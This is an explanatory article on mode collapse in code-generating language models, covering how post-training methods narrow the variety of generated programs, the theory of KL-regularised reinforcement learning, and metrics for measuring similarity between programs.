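# Mode collapse in generated code: whether post-training narrows it and how to measure the loss

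## What mode collapse is and why code is a special case

A language model shows mode collapse when it concentrates its output probability on a few answers, where the model it came from spread that probability over many. The term comes from older work on image generators, which sometimes learn to produce only a handful of pictures, and a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. Language models are usually compared with their base model, which has only been trained to predict text and code from a large collection of both. Post-training covers everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. Assistants follow instructions far better than base models, but their prose tends to vary less when someone repeats the same request many times. It is harder to tell whether their programs lose variety in the same way, partly because a program can be wrong in a way that a poem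 cannot, and partly because two programs with hardly a word in common can do the same job.

### How a model produces an answer, and what post-training changes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets, operators and indents. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a stop token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Early tokens can strongly affect the rest of the answer. For example, once a function opens with `seen = set()`, most other ways of writing it have become unlikely.

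Temperature is a number T, chosen by the user, that divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. A token with score $z_i$ gets probability $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, so T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Many studies also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.95, say). Both settings change how varied the samples are without changing the model, so a fair comparison of two models uses the same values for both.

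Post-training alters the model itself. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) defines the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of an example answer to each prompt. If there is one example per prompt and the model is flexible enough, the training objective is optimised when the model gives that answer with probability one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjusts the language model to increase that reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective but trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A newer method,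 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the human judgement with a program, such as a test suite. Both kinds of reward shift probability towards whatever scores highest, even when the margin is small.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the full training sequence of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers published the model after every stage. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. For the version that reasons before answering, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, DPO used about 200,000 preference pairs, and RLVR, the last stage, used about 105,000 prompts.

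### Several attempts at one problem

Because sampling is random, a programmer can ask for several programs and keep one that works. The standard score for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. For each problem, draw n samples (n at least k), run the tests, and count the m samples that pass. Then

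$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no passing program. With 16 samples of which 12 pass, pass@1 is 0.75, and pass@2 is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.75)², gives 0.9375, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample (pass@1) and 0.8 with a hundred (pass@100). They attributed the difference to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures, since extra samples help only if they can differ from the first. But pass@k does not measure variety, because a model that returns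 the same correct program a hundred times for each problem gets a perfect score.

### From an anecdote to controlled studies of prose

The idea entered discussion of language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post by the pseudonymous janus (2022). The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time at temperature 1 (that there is no one answer to this question), often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. Replies from davinci varied. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 concentrated it on 97.

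Raising the temperature did not undo this. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text kept to the same template until it became incoherent. janus also rewrote replies partway through and let the model continue, and most of them still ended with much the same sentence. This is decent evidence that the tuning had done something other than lower the effective temperature.

janus blamed RLHF, and the original title of the post said so. Several credible sources then reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF at all, and janus put a correction at the top. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The reply compares code-davinci-002 (a base model), text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). The pile-up on 97 did not occur in the RLHF model.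 Over four prompts the base model showed no consistent lead in entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. One suggested reason is that the KL penalty in RLHF holds the model near its base, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such tether.

Neither post settles the cause, because both rest on a handful of prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had barely described. Commenters also pointed out that text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so part of the contrast janus saw may come from a difference between base models. Another commenter raised a broader objection, doubting that next-token entropy was the right thing to measure. An OpenAI model overtrained for positive sentiment had once steered every story to a wedding party, yet its wording could have stayed as varied as ever. Similarly, a model can generate programs whose variable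 names change from sample to sample while the approach stays the same. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured the diversity of token predictions separately from the diversity of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the SFT model with an RLHF model trained from it. They also tested best-of-16, which draws sixteen summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. They scored each set for distinct word sequences, distance between sentence embeddings (lists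 of numbers that lie close together when texts mean similar things), and logical contradictions between sentences.

RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT summaries on the first two measures, but not meaningfully different on the third. Across different posts, with one summary from each, RLHF summaries were still less varied, but the difference was smaller. In this comparison, best-of-16 was at least as varied as SFT on the first two measures, so using a reward model cannot by itself explain the drop in variety. The RLHF summaries were also better, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data.

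This result supports a narrower claim than the one it is often cited to prove, that post-training makes models uniform. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their comparison excludes any diversity the base model had already lost during SFT. On their second task, following general instructions, initial experiments showed no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because the metrics suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty lowered per-input diversity instead of restoring it, and lowered quality too.

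Karouzos and colleagues do start from the base model. They report the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct items among 16 samples per prompt. On story prompts, the base Olmo 3 scored 6.9 and both fully post-trained versions scored near 2.6. A judging model preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the narrowing came with a large gain in quality. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards unrelated to fiction, kept nearly all the variety in their stories but won only about half the comparisons.

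Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known recent claim about sameness in generated prose in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even when they express different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Measuring how much would require a matched set of human answers,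 which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. They also did not compare each model with its own base model, so their study cannot show whether post-training caused the sameness.

### What changes when the answer is a program

Researchers can run generated programs against tests, separate those that pass from those that fail, and measure how varied the passing ones are. This sorting is only as reliable as the tests. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and a wrong program can pass them all. Prose has no comparable check, so no one can say for certain which of the story variants lost to mode collapse were failures.

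A program's text is a poor indicator of what it does. Chen and colleagues gave up scoring programs by their similarity to a reference solution because so many different programs can be equivalent. The text can also mislead language models that act as judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that adding superficial complexity to a faulty program can lead a judge to pass it as correct.

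Take a small task: given a list, report whether any value occurs twice. One solution compares every pair.

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(xs)):
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Another sorts the list first, which brings equal values next to each other.

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
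    ys = sorted(xs)
    for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]):
        if a == b:
            return True
    return False
```

A third remembers what it has met in a hash set, a structure that can look up a value in roughly constant time.

```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    seen = set()
    for x in xs:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

All three versions return the same result on any list of integers. On 10,000 distinct integers, the nested loops make about 50 million comparisons, sorting makes more than 100,000, and the hash set makes 10,000 lookups but uses extra memory. The versions also accept different inputs. The sorting version raises an error on a list that mixes numbers with strings, because Python cannot put those in order. The hash-set version raises an error on a list of lists, because Python cannot hash them. The nested loops handle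 both. These are therefore three different algorithms, and they behave differently on inputs that a short test suite may never include.

Renaming `seen` to `visited` changes only the text. Replacing the whole third body with `return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)` also changes the structure, but the method is still a hash set. A measure that counts either change as variety will give a different result from one that counts methods.

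In a hypothetical example, a base model asked for this function 16 times returns six hash-set solutions, three that sort, three that use nested loops and four broken programs. Its post-trained version returns 16 working hash-set solutions. Pass@1 rises from 0.75 to 1, while pass@5 is 1 for both models because any five of the base model's samples include one that works. Variety measured over all samples, including broken ones, drops sharply. Part of that drop comes from eliminating the broken programs, which is desirable, and the rest comes from losing two working methods, sorting and nested loops.

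Whether that is harmful depends on the use. For long lists of integers, the hash set is a sound default, and much of the uniformity in code is deliberate. Teams adopt automatic formatters and style guides so that everyone's code looks alike, and a standard idiom is easier to review than an original one. A post-trained model that always indents the same way has lost variety that its users didn't want.

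It also matters whether a model can still produce the other methods when asked. Dierking and colleagues draw this distinction for opinions. When they trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, the default shifted first, and the ability to argue the other side declined with further training. Similarly, a model may write a hash set by default but still write the sorting version when the prompt asks for it. Sixteen samples from a neutral prompt are not enough to distinguish that model from one that can no longer write the sorting version.

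### Within one model, across models, and against people

The complaint that AI systems all write the same code combines three questions, each with different evidence. Strictly, mode collapse is a loss of variety among one model's samples, and the natural comparison is with its own base model on the same prompts and settings.

Variety across models is separate from variety within one model. If one model always sorted and another always hashed, a user of both would still have two methods. If both models returned the same mixture of methods, the second would add nothing. Similarity between models could also have causes other than post-training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text, but leave the question open.

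Variety can also be measured against human code. Some of a base model's spread consists of mistakes and abandoned or half-relevant text, so its samples don't represent what programmers would write. Programmers also converge, having learned from the same textbooks. If 14 out of 16 working programmers would use a hash set for a task, then 16 hash sets from a model differ only slightly from human practice, however widely its base model's samples varied.

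## What the theory of reinforcement learning predicts

Suppose a developer trains the base model from the duplicate-checking example with reinforcement learning until it nearly always passes the tests. The sorting and nested-loop versions could disappear because the best model under the training objective doesn't produce them, or because training never reaches that best model. Under the usual objective, the best model has an exact formula, and a short derivation of it helps to tell these cases apart.

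### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the model answers it with program y. The reference model, usually the checkpoint where training starts, gives that program probability π_ref(y), and r(y) is the program's reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

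The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, the two sums combine into one:

$$F(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the single best model. Dividing the probability of program a by that of program b removes Z:

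$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model uses a hash set with probability 0.30, sorting with probability 0.15, and nested loops with probability 0.05, and makes an error the rest of the time. The table gives the optimum for two rewards. One is a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0. The other adds 0.5 for hash sets, as a reward model might if people liked that style.

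| Program | Reference model | Pass/fail, β = 0.25 | Pass/fail plus 0.5 for hash sets, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash set | 30% | 58.9% | 99.6% |
| Sorting | 15% | 29.5% | 0.3% |
| Nested loops | 5% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 50% | 1.8% | below 0.001% |

The pass/fail reward multiplies the weight of each of the three working methods by the same factor, e⁴ or about 55. Errors almost vanish and nested loops become twice as common, but the ratio among working programs stays 6:3:1. Variety across all samples may well fall as the errors disappear, but correct-only diversity, the variety among programs that pass, doesn't change.

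A smaller β removes more errors but does not change the ratio between correct methods. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. At exactly zero, the optimum no longer has to keep that ratio, because any model that always passes earns the full reward, whether it writes all three methods or only hash sets.

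The learned reward, by contrast, multiplies the odds of a hash set against either other method by e⁵, about 148, when the bonus is 0.5 and β = 0.1. Even an uncommon method can come to dominate, since the same bonus for nested loops would raise them from 10% of the working programs to 94%. The effect depends on the reward gap divided by β, so at β = 0.5 the bonus would change the odds by a factor of only 2.7.

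*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum. That probability does stay above zero, but it can be very small. In the last column of the table, nested loops keep 0.1%, so a user who drew 16 programs would have about a 2% chance of seeing one with nested loops.

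### How much collapse the objective builds in

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to argue that reinforcement learning often loses variety even when training works perfectly. They assume that training reaches the global optimum and that the model can represent any distribution. Their case is strong when rewards differ. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum favours the better one by more than 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value.

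When rewards are equal, the proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. It shows that equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare relative to the common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. But the equal-reward optimum still includes every correct answer that the model could produce before training.

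The formula also implies that, at β = 0.25, nested loops would need an extra reward of 0.25 × ln 6, about 0.45, to become as likely as hash sets. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding such a bonus to every answer above a quality threshold. Applied to code, this would equalise the probabilities of individual program texts rather than of methods, so a method that can be written in more ways would get a larger share of the probability.

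Their experiments with equal rewards gave two different results. In a toy problem with 100 possible answers, training kept the reference ratio between equally good answers, as the formula requires. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already favoured.

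When both numbers earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s, for every seed and every β above zero. The runs narrowed further than this optimum, so the cause must be how training changes the model.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

One popular explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For a target distribution p and a model π, the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p), averages log(π/p) over the model's answers. The forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), averages log(p/π) over the target's answers.

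The target here is the 6:3:1 mixture with no errors. A model that writes only hash sets has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51, but an infinite forward KL, because it never produces the other two methods in the target. A model that keeps the 6:3:1 mixture but makes errors 10% of the time has a forward KL of only 0.11 but an infinite reverse KL. This is why textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

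The derivation above shows that maximising reward with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL divergence to π*. Kruszewski and colleagues and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *The Choice of Divergence*) blame this for the loss of diversity and train with other divergences instead. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition that reverse KL reduces diversity comes from models too rigid to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly, which makes both the forward and reverse KL divergences zero. They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty, where equally rewarded answers again keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model.

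The reply is correct about the optimum but omits how weakly a small penalty pulls the model toward it. A model that writes only hash sets and one that keeps the 6:3:1 mixture both earn full reward, and their values of F differ by 0.51β. That difference is 0.13 at β = 0.25 but only 0.0005 at β = 0.001, small enough for sampling noise to hide. A flexible model could represent the varied mixture, but if it drifted away, almost nothing in the training signal would move it back.

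### Why common solutions gain on rare ones

Policy-gradient methods, the standard way to do this training, sample answers from the current model and raise the probability of those with above-average reward. In the simplest version, each possible outcome i has its own score z_i, and the softmax function (the conversion of scores to probabilities described earlier) turns the scores into probabilities p_i. With J as the mean reward and no KL penalty, following the gradient changes each score at the rate

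$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

For a program that passes, the rate is p_i(1 − J). In the example J starts at 0.5, so the scores initially grow at 0.15 for hash sets, 0.075 for sorting and 0.025 for nested loops. All three methods receive the same reward, but the score for hash sets grows six times as fast as the score for nested loops because the model samples hash sets six times as often. Hash sets also receive a larger share of the updates as their lead grows.

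If training in this example follows these equations until errors fall to 1%, with all errors counted as one outcome, the working programs are 88% hash sets, 9% sorting and 2% nested loops. The ratio of hash sets to nested loops rises from 6 to about 43, although both always earn the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the general form of this result in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation. The claim about regularisation is too strong, because a KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective keeps every method. The result also doesn't hold for every algorithm that optimises the original objective. Natural policy gradient, for example, rescales the updates so that the factor p_i drops out, and equally rewarded programs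 then gain at the same rate.

The narrowing also appears in actual training, outside the idealised equations. Sinha and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a model to move through a two-dimensional grid with four symmetric high-reward regions. GRPO is a common algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Even with an added bonus for randomness, the model put most of its probability on one of the four regions.

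Sampling in groups also introduces chance. In groups of eight, a program with a 5% probability is missing from about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), while one with a 30% probability is missing from about 6%. When nested loops are missing from a group, they get no credit for being correct, and any increase in the probability of hash sets comes partly from theirs. If a few unlucky groups push nested loops down to 1%, they will be missing from 92% of groups, and recovery becomes unlikely. This effect could produce the result GX-Chen and colleagues saw, in which almost every run settled on one number.

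Narrowing slows once the model solves a problem reliably. If all eight programs in a group pass, each one's reward equals the group average and the update is zero. At a 98% pass rate, this happens in about 85% of groups. Most of the narrowing should therefore happen while the model is still learning to solve the problem.

A strong KL penalty would oppose the drift, but many recipes leave it out. Kruszewski and colleagues cite three from 2025 that set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, including one from Mistral AI. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also had no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning stage.

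A language model uses the same parameters for every program it can write, rather than a separate score for each, so the programs are less independent than the equations assume. Rewarding a hash-set solution, for example, also makes `for x in xs` more likely, which makes some sorting solutions more likely too. The argument can therefore be used to predict the direction of the drift in a real model, but not its speed.

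### Narrowing from teachers and annotators

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but it can also remove methods. Its objective is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence to the training examples. This makes it mass-covering, meaning that it pushes the model to give probability to every method in the examples. However, the examples may contain only hash sets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that fitting new examples can make the model's existing behaviours less likely, whereas reinforcement learning can shift the answers it samples and leave other behaviours unchanged.

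The Olmo 3 checkpoints fit this account. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between sentence embeddings of 16 answers, over 15 tasks. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The developers then trained that model further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, and the result was only 38% less diverse than the base model. However, the second dataset also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of function calls, so the number of teachers was not the only difference.

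Fine-tuning does not always have to reduce variety either. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. In those cases, imitating the data well would reduce variety.

Preference tuning has a further source of narrowing in the people who supply the judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias: annotators tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no more correct. Zhang and colleagues (whose title refers to a prompting method for recovering variety) model the learned reward as true usefulness plus α times the log-probability of the answer under the base model. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

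$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as a lower temperature would. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the 6:3:1 ratio among equally useful programs becomes 36:9:1. The sharpening is part of the target, so better optimisation would not remove it.

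Zhang and colleagues estimated α using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant replies. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

These estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't reliably show how much it narrows a model. Raters may prefer likely text partly because it is clearer, which would be a legitimate reason to find it more helpful. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token program, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula, which makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1 but 6.7 at β = 0.001. HelpSteer also consists of general assistant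 replies, so it cannot show whether reviewers prefer the more familiar of two passing programs.

### Predictions that experiments can check

Fine-tuning on examples from a few similar teachers should cause the largest loss of any stage, and a pass/fail reward applied afterwards should not undo it. The fine-tuned model is usually the reference model for that later stage, and the optimum keeps its probability ratios between passing programs. The averages that Karouzos and colleagues report agree with the first prediction. After fine-tuning caused the 62% drop in the reasoning version, DPO removed another 4 percentage points and reinforcement learning restored about 4. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity, but most of the 15 tasks were unlike the ones those versions trained on, so that figure is weak evidence about programs written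 by a model trained on code rewards.

A reward that scores style should reduce correct-only diversity more than a pass/fail reward does, and the reduction should grow as β shrinks. Some test-based rewards should have the same effect. If the tests give extra credit for speed, or if nested loops run out of time on long lists, the three methods no longer earn the same reward and the optimal policy favours the faster ones. Before attributing the loss of a slow method to reinforcement learning, experimenters should check that the method still passed the tests.

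With a true pass/fail reward, the ratio among working methods should stay the same for every positive β, group size and random seed if the optimum determines the outcome. If the updates determine it instead, smaller groups and weaker penalties should lose more methods, and repeated runs from the same checkpoint should sometimes end with different methods dominant, especially when two methods start out about equally common. The results with the integers 1 and 2 support the second explanation, but a choice between two tokens is far simpler than a choice between algorithms.

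Pass/fail training should narrow solutions most on problems that the model solves only some of the time and where one method is already the most common. If the example starts with 10% errors instead of 50%, with the same 6:3:1 ratio, the equations give 76% hash sets, 19% sorting and 5% nested loops by the time errors reach 1%. Solutions to problems that the model always solves should hardly change, since all the attempts in a group get the same reward. Fine-tuning doesn't use rewards, so it can narrow solutions to easy problems too. After fine-tuning on two teachers, the Olmo model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on grade-school maths problems, where it was 92% accurate, and 54% on geometry problems, where it was 50% accurate.

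## Ways to tell whether two programs differ

To check whether training removed the sorting version, researchers have to pick out sorting solutions from thousands of samples that also differ in names, layout and minor style choices. They usually score pairs of programs for similarity, then combine the scores into one number for the whole set. Some pair scores depend only on the text, while others use the program's structure, its outputs, the steps it takes while running, or a judgement of its method. The choice matters a lot because some similarity scores are lower for two hash-set solutions than for a hash-set solution and a sorting one.

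### Shared text and shared tokens

The scores that take the least computation are computed on programs as sequences of tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and n-gram overlap is the share of these runs that two programs have in common. For example, with n = 2, the overlap is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens found in both programs divided by the number found in at least one. BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines the matches for runs of one to four tokens.

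These counts can be wrong in both directions. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses 30 pairs of short Python programs to test similarity measures. Two implementations of merge sort have a BLEU score of only 0.14. Two graph traversals score 0.92, even though one always moves to the nearest node and the other to the farthest, because their code differs only in whether it calls `min()` or `max()`.

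Plagiarism detectors can handle renaming, the simplest way to disguise a copy. JPlag converts each program to a sequence of structural tokens, such as the start of a loop, an assignment or a function call, and discards names, comments and layout. It then finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both sequences, marks it as matched, and repeats the search among the remaining tokens until no run above a minimum length is left. The similarity is the share of both programs' tokens that lie in matched runs. A run can match wherever it occurs, so moving a whole function changes the similarity little. But inserting a statement in the middle of a run can split it into pieces too short to count.

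Token overlap can rate two programs with different structures as more alike than two that differ mainly in their variable names. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the task of finding the largest value in a list of mixed types. Two solutions that differ mainly in their variable names have a single-token overlap of only 0.45, but a JPlag similarity of 1.00. Two solutions with different structures, one updating a running maximum in a loop and the other first building a list of numbers, have a token overlap of 0.56 and a JPlag similarity of 0.68. Le Bronnec and colleagues use JPlag to detect repeated implementations, but warn that it doesn't fully measure whether programs mean the same thing.

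Winnowing, the technique behind the plagiarism detector MOSS, saves work by comparing short fingerprints instead of whole programs. It converts each run of k symbols to a number (a hash), slides a window over w consecutive hashes, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. The overlap between two programs' fingerprints estimates how much code they share. With k = 5 and w = 4, any shared run of at least 8 symbols (k + w − 1) always produces a common hash, while shorter matches may be missed. Like JPlag, winnowing is usually applied after names and layout are removed, and it finds copied passages rather than shared approaches.

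### Syntax trees, dependency graphs and CodeBLEU

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which a loop is a node with branches for the loop variable, the sequence and the body. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, replace all names with standard ones and list every subtree of height 4 in each program. They then divide the number of distinct subtrees across both programs by the total number to get a distance, which falls as the programs share more subtrees. If no subtree repeats within a program, two identical programs score 0.5 rather than 0, because every subtree occurs exactly twice across the pair.

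Renaming variables or changing layout doesn't affect a comparison of syntax trees with standardized names, but choosing between equivalent constructions, such as a loop and a recursive call, does. In Zhang and Lu's set, the two merge sorts have a tree similarity of 0.55, which is lower than the similarity of 11 of the 18 pairs that use different algorithms. The nearest-node and farthest-node traversals have a similarity of 1.00.

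A program dependency graph has an edge from one statement to another if the first computes a value that the second uses or decides whether the second runs. In the hash-set version, `if x in seen` depends on the line that creates `seen`, on the loop, and on `seen.add(x)` in earlier iterations. Swapping two statements that don't affect each other leaves the graph unchanged, although it can break up a token match.

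Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, compared such graphs for C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. They replaced variables and numbers with placeholders, then updated each node's label three times by combining it with its neighbours' labels. Each final label describes the part of the graph within three edges of its node, and two graphs count as similar if they share many labels. The graph still depends on how the programmer divided the work into statements, so adding a helper variable changes it even though the method stays the same.

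CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores: n-gram matches, n-gram matches with extra weight for important tokens, syntax tree matches, and matches in data flow (which variables feed which others). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights that CodeBLEU's inventors recommend (0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4). It compares only programs in the same language, because n-grams depend on the language. Averaging doesn't help when the component scores miss the same difference. Zhang and Lu report a perfect match in both syntax tree and data flow for two route-planning programs that again differ only in choosing the nearest or the farthest stop. With the weights above, those two matches guarantee a CodeBLEU of at least 0.8.

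### Code embeddings

The studies of prose compared texts using embedding models, which also exist for code. These models turn each program into a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two programs is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. CodeBERTScore instead embeds each token in its context and pairs it with the closest token in the other program. Training determines which programs get similar embeddings, so no one can say exactly which differences an embedding leaves out.

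Embedding similarity scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. One embedding model, Jina, gave an average of 0.90 to Zhang and Lu's pairs with the same method and 0.84 to those with different methods, so a score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without calibration on pairs whose methods are known. Broken code can raise the measured variety. When Shypula and colleagues used embeddings alone, a base Llama 3.1 model looked more varied than its post-trained versions, although very few of the base model's programs ran properly.

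### What outputs can and cannot separate

Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs ignores how the programs are written. It needs no similarity threshold, because two outputs either match or don't. But if a task fixes the right output for every allowed input, two correct programs always agree, and even better tests cannot tell them apart. A model that writes all three duplicate finders and a model that writes only the hash-set version therefore both have a behavioural diversity of zero.

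When a task has only one correct output for each input, two programs whose outputs differ cannot both be correct. Behavioural diversity on such a task therefore comes from errors, and it disappears as a model approaches perfect accuracy, regardless of how varied its methods are. Behavioural diversity can measure variety among acceptable programs only if the task allows more than one output.

The table applies several measures to the three duplicate finders. It also includes a renamed copy of the hash-set version, with `values`, `visited` and `item` in place of `xs`, `seen` and `x`, and the one-line version, `return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)`. Name-blind matching is a simplified JPlag that replaces every name with the same symbol and counts matched runs of at least five tokens. The integer lists are `[]`, `[1, 2, 3]`, `[1, 2, 1]` and `[5, 5]`. The two odd inputs are `[1, "a", 1]` and `[[1], [1]]`,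 and an error counts as an output. The last column is illustrative and gives the verdict a programmer might reach.

| Pair | Two-token overlap (computed) | Name-blind matching (computed) | Same outputs, integer lists (computed) | Same outputs, odd inputs added (computed) | Same method? (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested loops and sorting | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.83 | No |
| Nested loops and hash set | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | No |
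| Sorting and hash set | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 | No |
| Hash set and renamed copy | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Hash set and one-line hash set | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

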